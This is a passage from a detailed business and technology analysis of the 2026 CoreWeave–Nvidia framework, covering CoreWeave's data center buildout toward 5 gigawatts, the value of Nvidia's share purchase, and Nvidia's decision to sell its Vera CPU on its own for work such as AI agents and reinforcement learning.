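These are intentions, and CoreWeave warned in the 8-K that they depend on the terms of the framework, "future execution of additional agreements and/or order forms" and other conditions. It added that those agreements "may not be completed or may contain different terms". Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, also used the word "intend" for these aims in *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*.

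The headings in CoreWeave's 8-K are also weak evidence that the framework is not binding. CoreWeave reported the completed share sale under the item for unregistered sales of shares, and the framework under "Other Events". It did not use the separate item for important binding agreements outside a company's ordinary business. The evidence is weak because CoreWeave did not use that item for the signed share purchase agreement either.

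CoreWeave also classed the plan to build more than 5 gigawatts by 2030 as a forward-looking statement. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over such statements if they label them as forward-looking and warn about what could go wrong. An investor who bought shares because of the 5-gigawatt figure would find it hard to sue CoreWeave merely for building less.

The aim of using Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave could be worth more to CoreWeave than the share purchase, but it is also the vaguest. The companies did not specify whether Nvidia would lend money, guarantee leases, buy sites or do something else. They gave no maximum amount and no deadline. The January announcement therefore gave CoreWeave no rent guarantee that it could show a landlord.

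It is also unclear how far the investment was meant to promote Nvidia's equipment. The companies announced no quantities or prices for Rubin, Vera or BlueField. CoreWeave had other reasons to buy Rubin systems early, since its customers' contracts already required Nvidia GPUs. Adopting Vera would be a bigger change, because CoreWeave's clusters used AMD and Intel CPUs.

Under the terms the companies have disclosed, CoreWeave keeps the $2 billion and Nvidia keeps the shares it bought even if they never sign the further agreements.

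### Testing CoreWeave's software for Nvidia's designs

The software aim concerns two products in particular, SUNK and Mission Control. It could give CoreWeave income without requiring it to buy GPUs.

SUNK is short for "Slurm on Kubernetes". Slurm is a program that divides a large cluster among its users. If a researcher requests 1,000 GPUs for two days, Slurm puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough machines are free. Kubernetes is designed for programs that must stay available, such as a chatbot, and restarts them or moves them to other machines when something fails. AI companies need to run both kinds of work, and without a combined system they may have to divide their GPUs into separate clusters. SUNK runs Slurm within Kubernetes, so the same machines can switch between training models and serving users.

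CoreWeave and its customers use Mission Control to set up equipment, monitor its performance and manage servers from installation to retirement. This matters in large clusters because a training job may use thousands of GPUs at once, and one faulty machine can hold up the rest.

Nvidia publishes reference architectures, which are tested cluster designs covering such things as which servers, network equipment and software to use and how to connect the hardware. Cloud companies and large businesses can follow one instead of designing their own. Under the framework, Nvidia and CoreWeave would first test whether CoreWeave's software works well with Nvidia's systems. If Nvidia then included the software in a reference architecture, a company building its own cluster could choose it along with Nvidia's hardware.

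CoreWeave could charge for software in data centers that someone else had paid for, and Nvidia could sell more hardware to customers who lack the expertise to run it. But some of those customers might be rival cloud companies. CoreWeave's skill at running large clusters is one of its main advantages over them, and selling them the software would give them part of that advantage.

The companies made stronger claims in the release's headings than in its text. In one heading, they wrote that the expanded relationship would "Offer CoreWeave Software to Global CSPs [cloud service providers] and Enterprises". In the text, they promised only to test the software and "work towards" including it. CoreWeave called this a "possible inclusion" in its legal notice at the end.

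CoreWeave was also cautious in its forecasts. Intrator told investors in February that the company planned to offer its software "outside of our data centers to the broader Nvidia ecosystem", as reported in Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. CoreWeave expected annualized revenue of $17 billion to $19 billion at the end of 2026 and over $30 billion at the end of 2027, but both figures excluded any income from selling its software to outsiders. Investors therefore had no estimate of what this part of the framework might be worth.

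### The value of the shares since January

The CoreWeave shares that Nvidia bought in January had lost value by the end of the first quarter. CoreWeave's stock option figures imply a share price between $77 and $80 on 31 March 2026. In that range, the shares were worth about $1.8 billion, roughly $200 million less than Nvidia had paid. Nvidia had not reduced its stake. Its disclosure for that date listed 47.2 million shares, according to the news site Parameter.

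Two weeks later, Jane Street paid $109 a share in its own private placement. At that price, Nvidia's January purchase would be worth $2.5 billion, a gain of 25 percent in less than three months. This gain came before CoreWeave's share price fell in October 2026. Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of Nvidia's purchase by about $229 million.

Nvidia's older CoreWeave shares protect it considerably against an overall loss. The January purchase loses money when CoreWeave trades below $87.20, but Nvidia's whole holding loses money only below about $50. At the end of March, the holding was worth about $3.7 billion and had cost Nvidia about $2.35 billion.

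## January 2026: the plan for more than 5 gigawatts by 2030, and what has been built

In a joint release, CoreWeave and Nvidia announced that they were expanding their relationship so that CoreWeave could "accelerate the buildout of more than 5 gigawatts of AI factories by 2030". They listed no sites, yearly targets or budget, and did not say whether the 5 gigawatts included power CoreWeave had already secured. CoreWeave reported in its year-end results that it had about 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power at the end of 2025, with more than 850 megawatts of it running.

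### A total or an addition

If the 5 gigawatts was a total, CoreWeave would have needed to find sites and electricity for only about 1.9 gigawatts more. The release's wording fits either reading. "Accelerate the buildout" suggests that some of the 5 gigawatts was already under way, which favors a total. Davis Polk, CoreWeave's law firm, described the aim as obtaining sites "to build more than 5 gigawatts". That sounds more like new construction, but neither the firm nor the release gave a starting point.

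CoreWeave's managers were clearer on their February 2026 earnings call. Verdict reported that the company aimed to add more than 5 gigawatts beyond its contracted footprint by 2030. Adding 5 gigawatts to the 3.1 contracted gives 8.1, which matches CoreWeave's later target of at least 8 gigawatts by 2030. The 5 gigawatts are therefore better read as an addition to contracted capacity, which makes the plan considerably larger than many readers of the January release would have assumed.

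"By 2030" can mean by the end of 2029 or by the end of 2030. CoreWeave may also count a gigawatt when it signs for the site, or only when the machines are running. Running capacity is the fairer test of a building plan, because a lease and a power contract can be signed before anything is built.

### Land, power and shell

Before CoreWeave can install GPUs, it needs land, power and a building shell, and much of this work has to happen in order. A developer finds land near a power line and applies to the electricity company for a connection. The electricity company works out whether its network can carry the load and what it must build first, possibly including a new substation. The developer gets permits, puts up the building, and installs transformers, backup power and cooling. A building with a live electricity supply that is ready for computers is called a "powered shell".

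The computers go in last, and CoreWeave needs only about three months to install them. On the company's November earnings call, chief executive Michael Intrator said he expected most of the 2.9 gigawatts contracted by September 2025 to take another 12 to 24 months to come into service.

CoreWeave leases most of its buildings, generally for 5 to 15 years, according to its report for the first quarter of 2026. Its customers typically sign for only two to five years. A landlord with a 15-year lease therefore has to trust CoreWeave to find new customers at least twice, when the original GPUs may be worth little. The landlord usually borrows to build, so its lender has to trust CoreWeave as well.

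One of CoreWeave's leases covers several buildings at a single site with 525 megawatts of power, which the landlord expects to deliver in phases in 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave will pay between $18.7 billion and $19.6 billion in rent over 16 years, or about $1.2 billion a year. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase would cover about 20 months of that rent. The exact rent depends on what the landlord spends on construction, up to a maximum, so CoreWeave bears part of the risk that construction costs more than planned.

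### How Nvidia's "financial strength" could help

Nvidia could use its finances to help CoreWeave obtain sites in several ways, and the risks to Nvidia differ.

Nvidia could lease a site in its own name and sublet it to CoreWeave. The landlord would have Nvidia as its tenant and would hardly need to consider CoreWeave's finances. If CoreWeave failed, Nvidia would still owe the rent, but it would control the building and could offer it to another cloud company that uses Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave would get the site sooner, but its main supplier would be its landlord.

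Nvidia could instead guarantee CoreWeave's lease, which would cost Nvidia nothing unless CoreWeave defaulted. If Nvidia guaranteed the whole of a lease like the 525-megawatt one, with level rent, and CoreWeave defaulted after five years, about $13 billion of rent would still be due, more than six times what Nvidia paid for its shares in January. Nvidia would lose less if the landlord found another tenant, but finding one would probably be hardest when demand for AI computing had fallen, which is also when CoreWeave would be most likely to default.

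A guarantee can also make the building cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer borrows $5 billion and its lender charges 10 percent because the tenant is CoreWeave. If Nvidia's guarantee reduced the rate to 6 percent, the developer would save $200 million a year in interest and could pass some of that on as lower rent.

The third possibility is a loan to CoreWeave or to the developer. CoreWeave has itself financed developers on a small scale. In October 2024 it agreed to lend up to $305 million, at 13 percent interest, to a company building a data center of up to 78 megawatts for it. The loan pays for essential equipment at the site and is secured by that equipment. CoreWeave has also agreed to help fund a data center campus if the joint venture developing it cannot raise enough from outside lenders, and estimated in March 2026 that this could cost it up to $200 million.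 Nvidia could make the same kinds of commitment for much larger sites.

### The evidence that Nvidia has supported CoreWeave's sites

CoreWeave mentions no lease, guarantee or loan from Nvidia in the notes on leases, commitments, debt and related parties in its March 2026 financial statements. The security it describes for its landlords comes from banks, as letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its client does not. CoreWeave had $314 million of these outstanding, mostly to support leases. Each one reduces the amount CoreWeave can borrow under its main credit line, so replacing some of them with an Nvidia guarantee could let it borrow more.

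The letters of credit were small compared with the leases. CoreWeave valued its operating lease obligations at about $10 billion, and had signed leases worth much more that had not yet begun. Most landlords had evidently accepted CoreWeave's own promise to pay, or its customer contracts, without much security from a bank. CoreWeave could therefore secure sites without Nvidia's backing, although that backing might have helped it get more sites or better terms.

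The first-quarter statements cover only the two months after the announcement, and Nvidia could have agreed to help later. By July 2026 it had guaranteed leases for other data center companies. But Jensen Huang said in October that CoreWeave needed no backstop, which would be odd if Nvidia had just guaranteed a large share of its rent.

A month later, Intrator told investors that most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. Nvidia's help could mean guarantees or loans for sites, but it could equally mean more time to pay for GPUs, which would not help finish a building. CoreWeave's unsold-capacity agreement with Nvidia might also reassure a landlord, but it predates the January plan, and Nvidia pays for computing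 under it only once the machines are running.

### What 5 gigawatts would cost

CoreWeave's equipment had cost roughly $30 billion per gigawatt by the end of March 2026, based on its accounts. The company had spent $26.6 billion on computers, networking and other technology that was in service, and $3.9 billion on data center equipment and improvements to leased buildings. It had just over 1 gigawatt running.

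CoreWeave's plans for 2026 give a similar figure. Verdict reported that Intrator expected capital spending of at least $30 billion, and CoreWeave's forecast for active power implies growth of about 1 gigawatt during the year.

New capacity may cost more than this. In its third-quarter 2025 results announcement, CoreWeave (2025) described a plan to spend up to $6 billion equipping a site in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that would start with 100 megawatts. If the full $6 billion paid for only those 100 megawatts, the cost would be $60 billion per gigawatt. It would be lower if the money also covered a later expansion.

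| Basis of the estimate | Equipment cost per gigawatt | Cost of 5 gigawatts | Nvidia's $2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment in service, March 2026 | about $30 billion | about $150 billion | 1.3% |
| Spending and growth planned for 2026 | at least $30 billion | at least $150 billion | at most 1.3% |
| Lancaster site, first 100 megawatts | up to $60 billion | up to $300 billion | at least 0.7% |

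These figures mostly exclude the buildings, which CoreWeave pays for through rent. At the rates in the 525-megawatt lease, renting buildings for 5 gigawatts would cost a little over $11 billion a year, not including electricity and staff.

The total is lower if the plan's 5 gigawatts included the 0.85 gigawatts CoreWeave already had running in January 2026. Equipping the remaining 4.15 gigawatts would cost about $125 billion at the lower rate of $30 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's $2 billion is a small part of any of these estimates. At the same rate, it would equip about 67 megawatts, and CoreWeave added that much capacity in less than a month, on average, during 2026.

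### What CoreWeave has built

CoreWeave nearly tripled its active power in the year to September 2026.

| Gigawatts | Active power | Added in the quarter | Contracted power | Contracted but not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 0.59 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| December 2025 | over 0.85 | 0.26 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| March 2026 | over 1.0 | about 0.15 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 | nearly 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
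| September 2026 | over 1.7 | about 0.2 | over 4.6 | 2.9 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | over 1.85 | about 0.15 | no forecast | |

The two 2025 rows come from CoreWeave's results. The Energy Mag reported the June figures, including nearly 500 megawatts added in the quarter, which is consistent with a little over 1 gigawatt in March. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) provides the September 2026 figures and the year-end forecast. The quarterly additions are approximate because CoreWeave rounds its totals and often reports them as "more than" a given number.

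CoreWeave's active power grows unevenly because a large building may open in one quarter and nothing comparable in the next. It grew about as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The third-quarter increase was less than half that of the second quarter, and the forecast increase for the fourth is smaller still, though CoreWeave could exceed it.

In November 2026, CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capital spending but left its forecast for active power unchanged. Global Data Center Hub attributed the improvement to higher prices and a different mix of business. CoreWeave's capital spending reached $14.5 billion in the third quarter, partly because the company had brought deliveries forward, while active power rose by only about 200 megawatts. Some of that equipment may be for sites that open later. Some may cost more per megawatt than older models, in which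 case the estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt is too low.

Contracted power grew by about 1.7 gigawatts over the year, while active power grew by about 1.1. Contracts are weaker evidence of progress than running data centers, but CoreWeave has signed leases for much of the contracted total. At the end of March 2026, it owed $40.7 billion over the life of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and offices. That sum excludes the 525-megawatt site and another group of leases for 363 megawatts, whose rents also depend on construction costs. If the $40.7 billion buys space at roughly the same price as the 525-megawatt lease, it covers about 1.1 gigawatts. Together, the signed leases would account for about 2 of the 2.5 gigawatts that CoreWeave had contracted but was not yet running. The rest could be sites that CoreWeave is building itself, or leases that have begun on buildings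 that don't yet have computers.

It is unclear how much of this growth is due to Nvidia's plan. CoreWeave added more than 600 megawatts of contracted power in the third quarter of 2025, before the companies announced the plan, and its customers' orders would have given it reason to keep expanding anyway.

### The pace needed to reach the target

CoreWeave had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September 2026. The table shows how much it would have to add each year after that under each reading of the plan.

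| Gigawatts of active power | Target of 5 in total | Target of 8 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Still to add | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Needed each year, if the deadline is the end of 2030 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Needed each year, if the deadline is the end of 2029 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Added in the year to September 2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the plan meant 5 gigawatts in total, CoreWeave is on course to meet it. At its present pace, it would reach 5 gigawatts in the autumn of 2029 and have about 6.4 running at the end of 2030. It would not reach 8 gigawatts until the middle of 2032.

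The larger target is still possible, because CoreWeave has been adding more capacity each year. It added about 0.5 gigawatts in 2025 and expects to add about 1 in 2026. If its annual additions then grew by just under 20 percent a year, CoreWeave would reach 8 gigawatts at the end of 2030. To reach 8 gigawatts a year earlier, it would have to increase its additions by about 40 percent a year. Both rates are well below the doubling expected between 2025 and 2026, but each percentage point of growth now requires more construction and money.

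Signing contracts for power is probably not the main obstacle. CoreWeave needs to contract another 3.4 gigawatts to reach a total of 8. At last year's pace, it would reach that total by the autumn of 2028, leaving about two years to build before the end of 2030. If the target refers only to contracted power, CoreWeave is well ahead of schedule.

So far, CoreWeave has been bringing contracted power into service at about the speed Intrator predicted. In November 2025 he expected the "overwhelming majority" of the 2.9 gigawatts then under contract to enter service within 12 to 24 months. Another year like the last one would bring active power to about 2.8 gigawatts in September 2027. Some of that capacity may come from newer contracts, though, so individual sites could be late even if the total is on time.

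### Why sites run late

The best-documented example is the outside developer's data center that was behind schedule in November 2025. On that month's earnings call, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether the cause was a shortage of electricity, workers or equipment. Intrator blamed the powered shell and said there was "plenty of power right now" and enough for the next couple of years.

This can be true even though CoreWeave warned before its public offering that access to power was a major bottleneck. A region may generate enough electricity while a particular building still lacks the substation, transformers or finished electrical work needed to use it. CoreWeave's GPUs cannot run if either the electricity or the equipment is missing.

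Intrator declined to identify the developer. The analyst had asked whether the problem involved Core Scientific, a data center company that CoreWeave had tried to buy. That deal collapsed in October 2025 because Core Scientific's shareholders wanted a higher price. CoreWeave was still leasing about 590 megawatts from Core Scientific, around a fifth of its contracted power and about the most it had with any one provider.

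The delay left CoreWeave with equipment it had no building for. CoreWeave records equipment as construction in progress and counts it as capital spending only once it enters service. The construction in progress balance grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave also cut its forecast of capital spending for the year from between $20 billion and $23 billion to between $12 billion and $14 billion (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*). Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, expected most of that reduction to appear as construction in progress until the equipment could be installed.

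The delay postponed CoreWeave's revenue from the affected contract but did not reduce the contract's total value. CoreWeave's revenue that autumn averaged roughly $10.6 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, opening a 100-megawatt site three months late postpones about $265 million in revenue. Some costs are still due on schedule, and Agrawal told investors that CoreWeave begins paying for a data center before it can record any revenue from it.

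Intrator expected the company to make up most of the delay in the first quarter of 2026. Active power rose by only about 150 megawatts in that quarter and by nearly 500 in the next. This suggests the recovery took longer than he predicted. However, CoreWeave does not report when individual sites open, and the second-quarter increase may have come mainly from other buildings.

A late site can also bring forward CoreWeave's loan repayments. Under an $8.5 billion facility the company arranged in March 2026, repayments generally begin after June 2027, but they can begin earlier for a data center that misses its delivery requirements. CoreWeave could then have to start repaying part of the loan before the site has earned much.

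CoreWeave has responded by spreading its business among more developers and by building some sites itself, including Lancaster and another in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Building its own sites gives it more control over the work, but it also has to handle the contractors and cost overruns that a landlord otherwise would.

Intrator argued that delays will matter less as CoreWeave grows. A 100-megawatt site is 17 percent of capacity for a company running 590 megawatts, but only about 3 percent for one running 2.9 gigawatts. This argument holds if sites run late for unrelated reasons. But Intrator called the problem "systemic" and blamed supply chains that the whole industry uses. A shortage of transformers or electricians could delay many of CoreWeave's sites at once, and having more sites would then offer little protection. Executives and investors also told The Information in December 2025 that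 delays would be one of the defining themes of 2026.

Permits can also delay construction, because residents who object to a data center's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills can use the permit process to challenge it. Developers can do little to speed up a planning board or a court.

CoreWeave's expansion abroad adds to these risks. By September 2026, more than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power, over a quarter of the total, was outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub considered grid connections, transmission lines and permits harder to secure in India and Indonesia than power contracts. CoreWeave has not disclosed how much of its foreign capacity is running. Only 12 percent of its long-lived assets, mainly equipment and leased buildings, were outside the United States in March, so most of the foreign capacity had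 probably not yet opened.

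## January 2026: Nvidia decides to sell the Vera CPU on its own

In their joint release of 26 January, CoreWeave and Nvidia listed Vera CPUs among the products that CoreWeave intended to adopt early, subject to further agreements. They listed Vera separately from the Rubin platform, Nvidia's new generation of AI systems, which includes Vera chips. That suggests a use for the CPU outside that platform, but the companies did not mention selling it alone.

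Jensen Huang told Ed Ludlow of Bloomberg about the decision the same day. Ludlow posted Huang's remarks on social media, and TechSpot and other technology sites reported them from his post. "We're going to offer Vera CPUs as a standalone part of the infrastructure," Huang said, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Vera CPU will be a competitor to AMD EPYC*. Customers already using Nvidia's GPUs would be able to run their CPU work on Nvidia chips too.

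Huang also said that CoreWeave was "going to have to race" if it wanted to be the first to install Vera CPUs, but he did not promise that it would be. Some reporters took this as a promise, including Zuhair in *NVIDIA's "Dearest" Neocloud, CoreWeave, to Get Early Access to Next-Gen Vera CPUs*. Bloomberg Law carried Bloomberg's more careful wording, that CoreWeave would be "among the first" to deploy Nvidia's forthcoming products.

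PC Gamer's *Not content with utter GPU domination, Nvidia's new Vera chip is coming* reported that CoreWeave would buy up to $6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including Vera chips. CoreWeave disclosed no such order in January. The figure may be a misreading of the $6.3 billion agreement of September 2025, in which Nvidia is the buyer.

### Whether it was the first time

Huang said, "For the very first time, we're going to be offering Vera CPUs". Taken literally, this is uninformative, because Vera was a new chip that nobody could yet buy in any form. Nvidia had supplied a CPU as a separate product before, but PC Gamer took Huang to mean that it never had.

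Nvidia was already selling its previous data center CPU, Grace, without a GPU years earlier. Nvidia uses the name "Superchip" both for a module that combines a Grace CPU with a GPU and for the Grace CPU Superchip, which is two Grace CPUs joined together. In May 2023 Nvidia announced that Isambard 3, a British supercomputer, would use 384 of the CPU-only modules, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Grace Drives Wave of New Energy-Efficient Arm Supercomputers* (2023). Nvidia described it as a "non-accelerated" supercomputer, meaning one without GPUs or similar chips. The machine has 55,296 CPU cores, according to the University of Exeter's user guide, *NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip*. Nvidia also sells a single Grace CPU, the Grace CPU C1, for smaller servers.

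Nvidia had already named a buyer of CPU-only Vera servers two months before the interview. In November 2025, *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide* (Porter, 2025), a post on Nvidia's blog, announced that Horizon, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), would use "NVIDIA Vera CPU servers" alongside its GPU systems. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) confirmed the plan that month. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* lists 4,752 Vera servers with two CPUs each, so Horizon's design calls for about 9,500 Vera chips with no GPU attached.

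This is hard to reconcile with another of Huang's remarks, that Nvidia had not announced any "CPU design wins". He may have been thinking only of commercial customers.

The main change in January was whom Nvidia wanted to sell its CPUs to. Grace's CPU-only versions had been a sideline, and The Decoder described Grace as almost exclusively available in modules with a GPU. On 5 January, Nvidia (2026) was still presenting Vera as one of six chips that together made "One Incredible AI Supercomputer". Three weeks later, Huang was offering it for any CPU work in a data center.

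Nvidia gave details of the offer in later documents. In March, Nvidia (2026) described servers with one or two Vera chips, as it had for Grace, and added a rack of 256 Vera CPUs with no GPUs. In June, it announced that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would sell CPU-only Vera servers, which it called "the first standard CPU option beyond x86". Nvidia had sold CPUs alone before, but it had not tried to make one a normal choice for companies that buy servers in bulk.

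### Arm, x86 and Nvidia's own core

A processor's instruction set defines the basic operations it can perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, and the binary code for each. Programmers write in human-readable languages, and a program called a compiler translates their work into these codes. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use the x86 instruction set. Vera uses Arm, which the British company of that name licenses to chip designers. A program compiled only for x86 will not run directly on Vera. Its developers have to recompile it for Arm, or users have to run it through translation software, which usually slows it down.

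A chip company can license a finished core design from Arm, or it can license only the instruction set and design its own core. For Grace, Nvidia licensed Arm's Neoverse V2 core, which was also available to competitors. For Vera, Nvidia designed a core called Olympus, its first custom core in almost a decade, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU in Detail*.

Olympus is a "wide" core, meaning it works on many instructions at once. It can decode ten instructions per clock cycle, compared with six for Grace's core and eight for AMD's Zen 5. Nvidia aimed for 1.5 times as much work per cycle as Grace. Vera has 88 of these cores, while the AMD chip Nvidia later chose for comparison has 128. Cloud companies have traditionally wanted as many cores as possible because they rent them out individually, but Nvidia argued that AI work benefits more from fast cores, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA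 Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported from a chip conference.

Each core can run two threads, or separate streams of instructions, for a total of 176. On most server CPUs with this feature, the two threads compete for the same parts of the core, so a busy thread can slow down the other. Vera gives each thread a fixed share, which makes performance more predictable. A thread with half a core still runs more slowly than one with a whole core, so operators can choose between running more threads and running fewer, faster ones.

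### Memory, the GPU link and power

Nvidia described the rest of the chip in a July 2026 technical paper, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones and laptops. One chip can have up to 1.5 terabytes of it and move up to 1.2 terabytes of data a second between memory and cores. By Nvidia's estimate, a full set of memory draws 30 to 40 watts, while the memory in many large conventional servers draws well over 100. All 88 cores sit on one piece of silicon. AMD divides its largest CPUs' cores among as many as 16 pieces, and data takes longer to travel between pieces than within one.

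NVLink-C2C connects Vera to a GPU at up to 1.8 terabytes a second, or 900 gigabytes in each direction. Nvidia says this is seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6, the latest version of the standard connection that Vera supports. The link also lets the CPU and GPU use each other's memory directly, so software does not have to keep copying data between them.

Buyers of CPU-only servers get no benefit from Vera's GPU link, although the same technology joins the two CPUs in a dual-chip server. That link is Vera's strongest advantage over x86 chips inside an Nvidia GPU system, so a standalone Vera has to compete on its cores, memory, power use and price.

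The table uses the comparison in ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU*, which follows Nvidia's technical paper.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
| Cores | 72 | 88 |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Maximum memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Maximum memory bandwidth | 512 GB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to GPU, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Processor power | 250 W | 250–450 W |

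Memory bandwidth grew much faster than the number of cores. Each Vera core has almost 14 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, nearly double that of a Grace core. This matters for programs that spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

Vera can also use more power than Grace. Nvidia gives its range as 250 to 450 watts, five to nine times the 50 watts PC Gamer reported. The 256 processors in Nvidia's CPU rack would therefore draw 64 to 115 kilowatts, before counting memory, networking and cooling. In *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, TACC's director, Stanzione (2026), expected a Horizon rack with 144 Vera chips to draw more than 100 kilowatts, or about 700 watts or more per chip, including the rest of the rack's equipment.

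### One agent task, step by step

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model generates an instruction, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The model runs on GPUs, while CPUs handle most of the other work, including searching files, preparing the model's input, running code and checking results, as *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains.

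Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The timings below are invented, and the fast CPU is exactly twice as fast as the slow one.

| Step | Chip | Seconds with slow CPU | Seconds with fast CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gathers the request and relevant files | CPU | 2 | 1 |
| The model generates a search of the code | GPU | 4 | 4 |
| Software runs the search | CPU | 4 | 2 |
| The model writes a correction | GPU | 8 | 8 |
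| Software builds the program and tests it | CPU | 18 | 9 |
| The model revises the correction after a failed test | GPU | 6 | 6 |
| Software repeats the tests, which pass | CPU | 16 | 8 |
| The model writes a summary for the programmer | GPU | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 60 | 40 |

The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code cannot damage anything else. With the slow CPU, the GPU works for 20 of the 60 seconds and waits for the other 40. With the fast CPU, it waits for only 20.

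In a real data center, the GPU would work on other agents' tasks during those waits. It would be idle only when no other task is ready, which depends on the number and speed of the operator's CPUs. For simplicity, the next table assumes that each chip handles one job at a time and that software overlaps the tasks perfectly when there are several agents.

| Invented figures | Tasks per hour | Time the GPU is busy | Shortest time per task |
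|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one slow CPU | 60 | 33% | 60 seconds |
| One agent, one fast CPU | 90 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| Many agents, one slow CPU | 90 | 50% | 60 seconds |
| Many agents, two slow CPUs | 180 | 100% | 60 seconds |
| Many agents, one fast CPU | 180 | 100% | 40 seconds |

Two slow CPUs keep the GPU as busy as one fast one, but the fast CPU gets each programmer an answer sooner. An operator that cares only about keeping expensive GPUs busy can buy more of whichever CPU does more work per dollar, if it has the space and power for them.

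### How much the CPU matters in practice

The CPU's share of the work varies widely among agents. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two computers. For an agent that generated the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, the tool running on the CPU took up to 88 percent of the time. For one that solved math problems using an online calculator, the model took 77 to 88 percent.

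A faster GPU can make the CPU more of a bottleneck. In a coding agent, running code on the CPU took 38 percent of the time on one set of tasks with a cheaper GPU, and up to 65 percent on a computer with a faster GPU. The two computers also had different CPUs, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers, some of whom work for Intel, which sells CPUs, tested only fairly small models. A larger model takes longer to run on the same GPU, so the CPU's share of the time would be smaller.

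A faster CPU also doesn't speed up all the work that runs on it. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's responses to 39 computing tasks and replayed them, so that every run involved the same tool calls. When they raised the clock speed of a desktop Intel chip 2.2 times, from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, the CPU part of a typical task finished only 1.15 times as fast. That is about the result expected if only a quarter of that time depended on clock speed. The rest could include fixed delays and time spent waiting for storage or memory.

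The gain rose to 1.34 times with eight agents running at once, which is closer to how a data center operates. Vera differs from that desktop chip in memory and core design, so these results cannot predict its performance. But they show that a core twice as fast will not necessarily halve an agent's CPU time, although the invented example assumed it would.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses both kinds of chip. Developers have a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. If the task is to write software, GPUs generate the attempts and adjust the model, and CPUs run the test environment for every attempt. *RollArt* (2025) describes a training system that places the environments on separate CPU clusters for this reason.

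Suppose, again with invented figures, that a round of training needs 1,000 attempts and each takes 60 seconds of CPU time. If the developer can run 500 environments at once, the CPU work takes at least two minutes. If the GPUs need only one minute to generate all the attempts, they spend at least another minute waiting. The developer can remove the wait by doubling the number of environments or by running each one twice as fast.

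Nvidia designed its CPU rack for this kind of work. The company advertises that the rack can run more than 22,500 environments at once, one on each core.

A developer may still need few CPUs compared with GPUs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports using 512 Nvidia GPUs and up to 2,000 environments on separate machines to train a model to operate a computer. If each environment needed four cores, about 91 Vera chips could run all 2,000.

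Better software can also reduce the waiting. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system that runs many attempts at once, so that GPUs can generate text for some attempts while other attempts wait for tools. Better scheduling, without faster chips, let the training system in *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) keep its GPUs 93 percent busy on average, compared with 45 percent for a widely used alternative. A developer whose GPUs are often idle might therefore try new software before buying new CPUs.

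### Why Nvidia wanted to sell it separately

The most direct reason was that companies were buying more server CPUs to run AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* argued that Nvidia was targeting this demand more than the ordinary cloud server market, where AMD and Intel were established. Nvidia had to develop Vera for its Rubin systems anyway, so separate sales would help pay for the design.

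Designing its own core reduced the royalties Nvidia owed Arm. According to ServeTheHome, companies that license only Arm's instruction set pay much lower royalties than those that use its finished cores. It also meant that competitors could not buy the same core from Arm.

Vera could protect Nvidia's GPU business too. If customers' CPUs cannot keep up, a faster GPU sits idle more and is worth less to them. ServeTheHome also saw the chip as a way to discourage customers from pairing Rubin GPUs with another company's CPUs. An operator that used Vera throughout its data center would have another reason to buy Nvidia's GPUs next time, because its software would already suit both.

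CoreWeave was a useful early customer for this plan because it still used AMD and Intel CPUs alongside its Nvidia GPUs. It also had some experience with Nvidia's Arm chips, since its GB200 systems contain Grace CPUs.

### Why a buyer might keep x86

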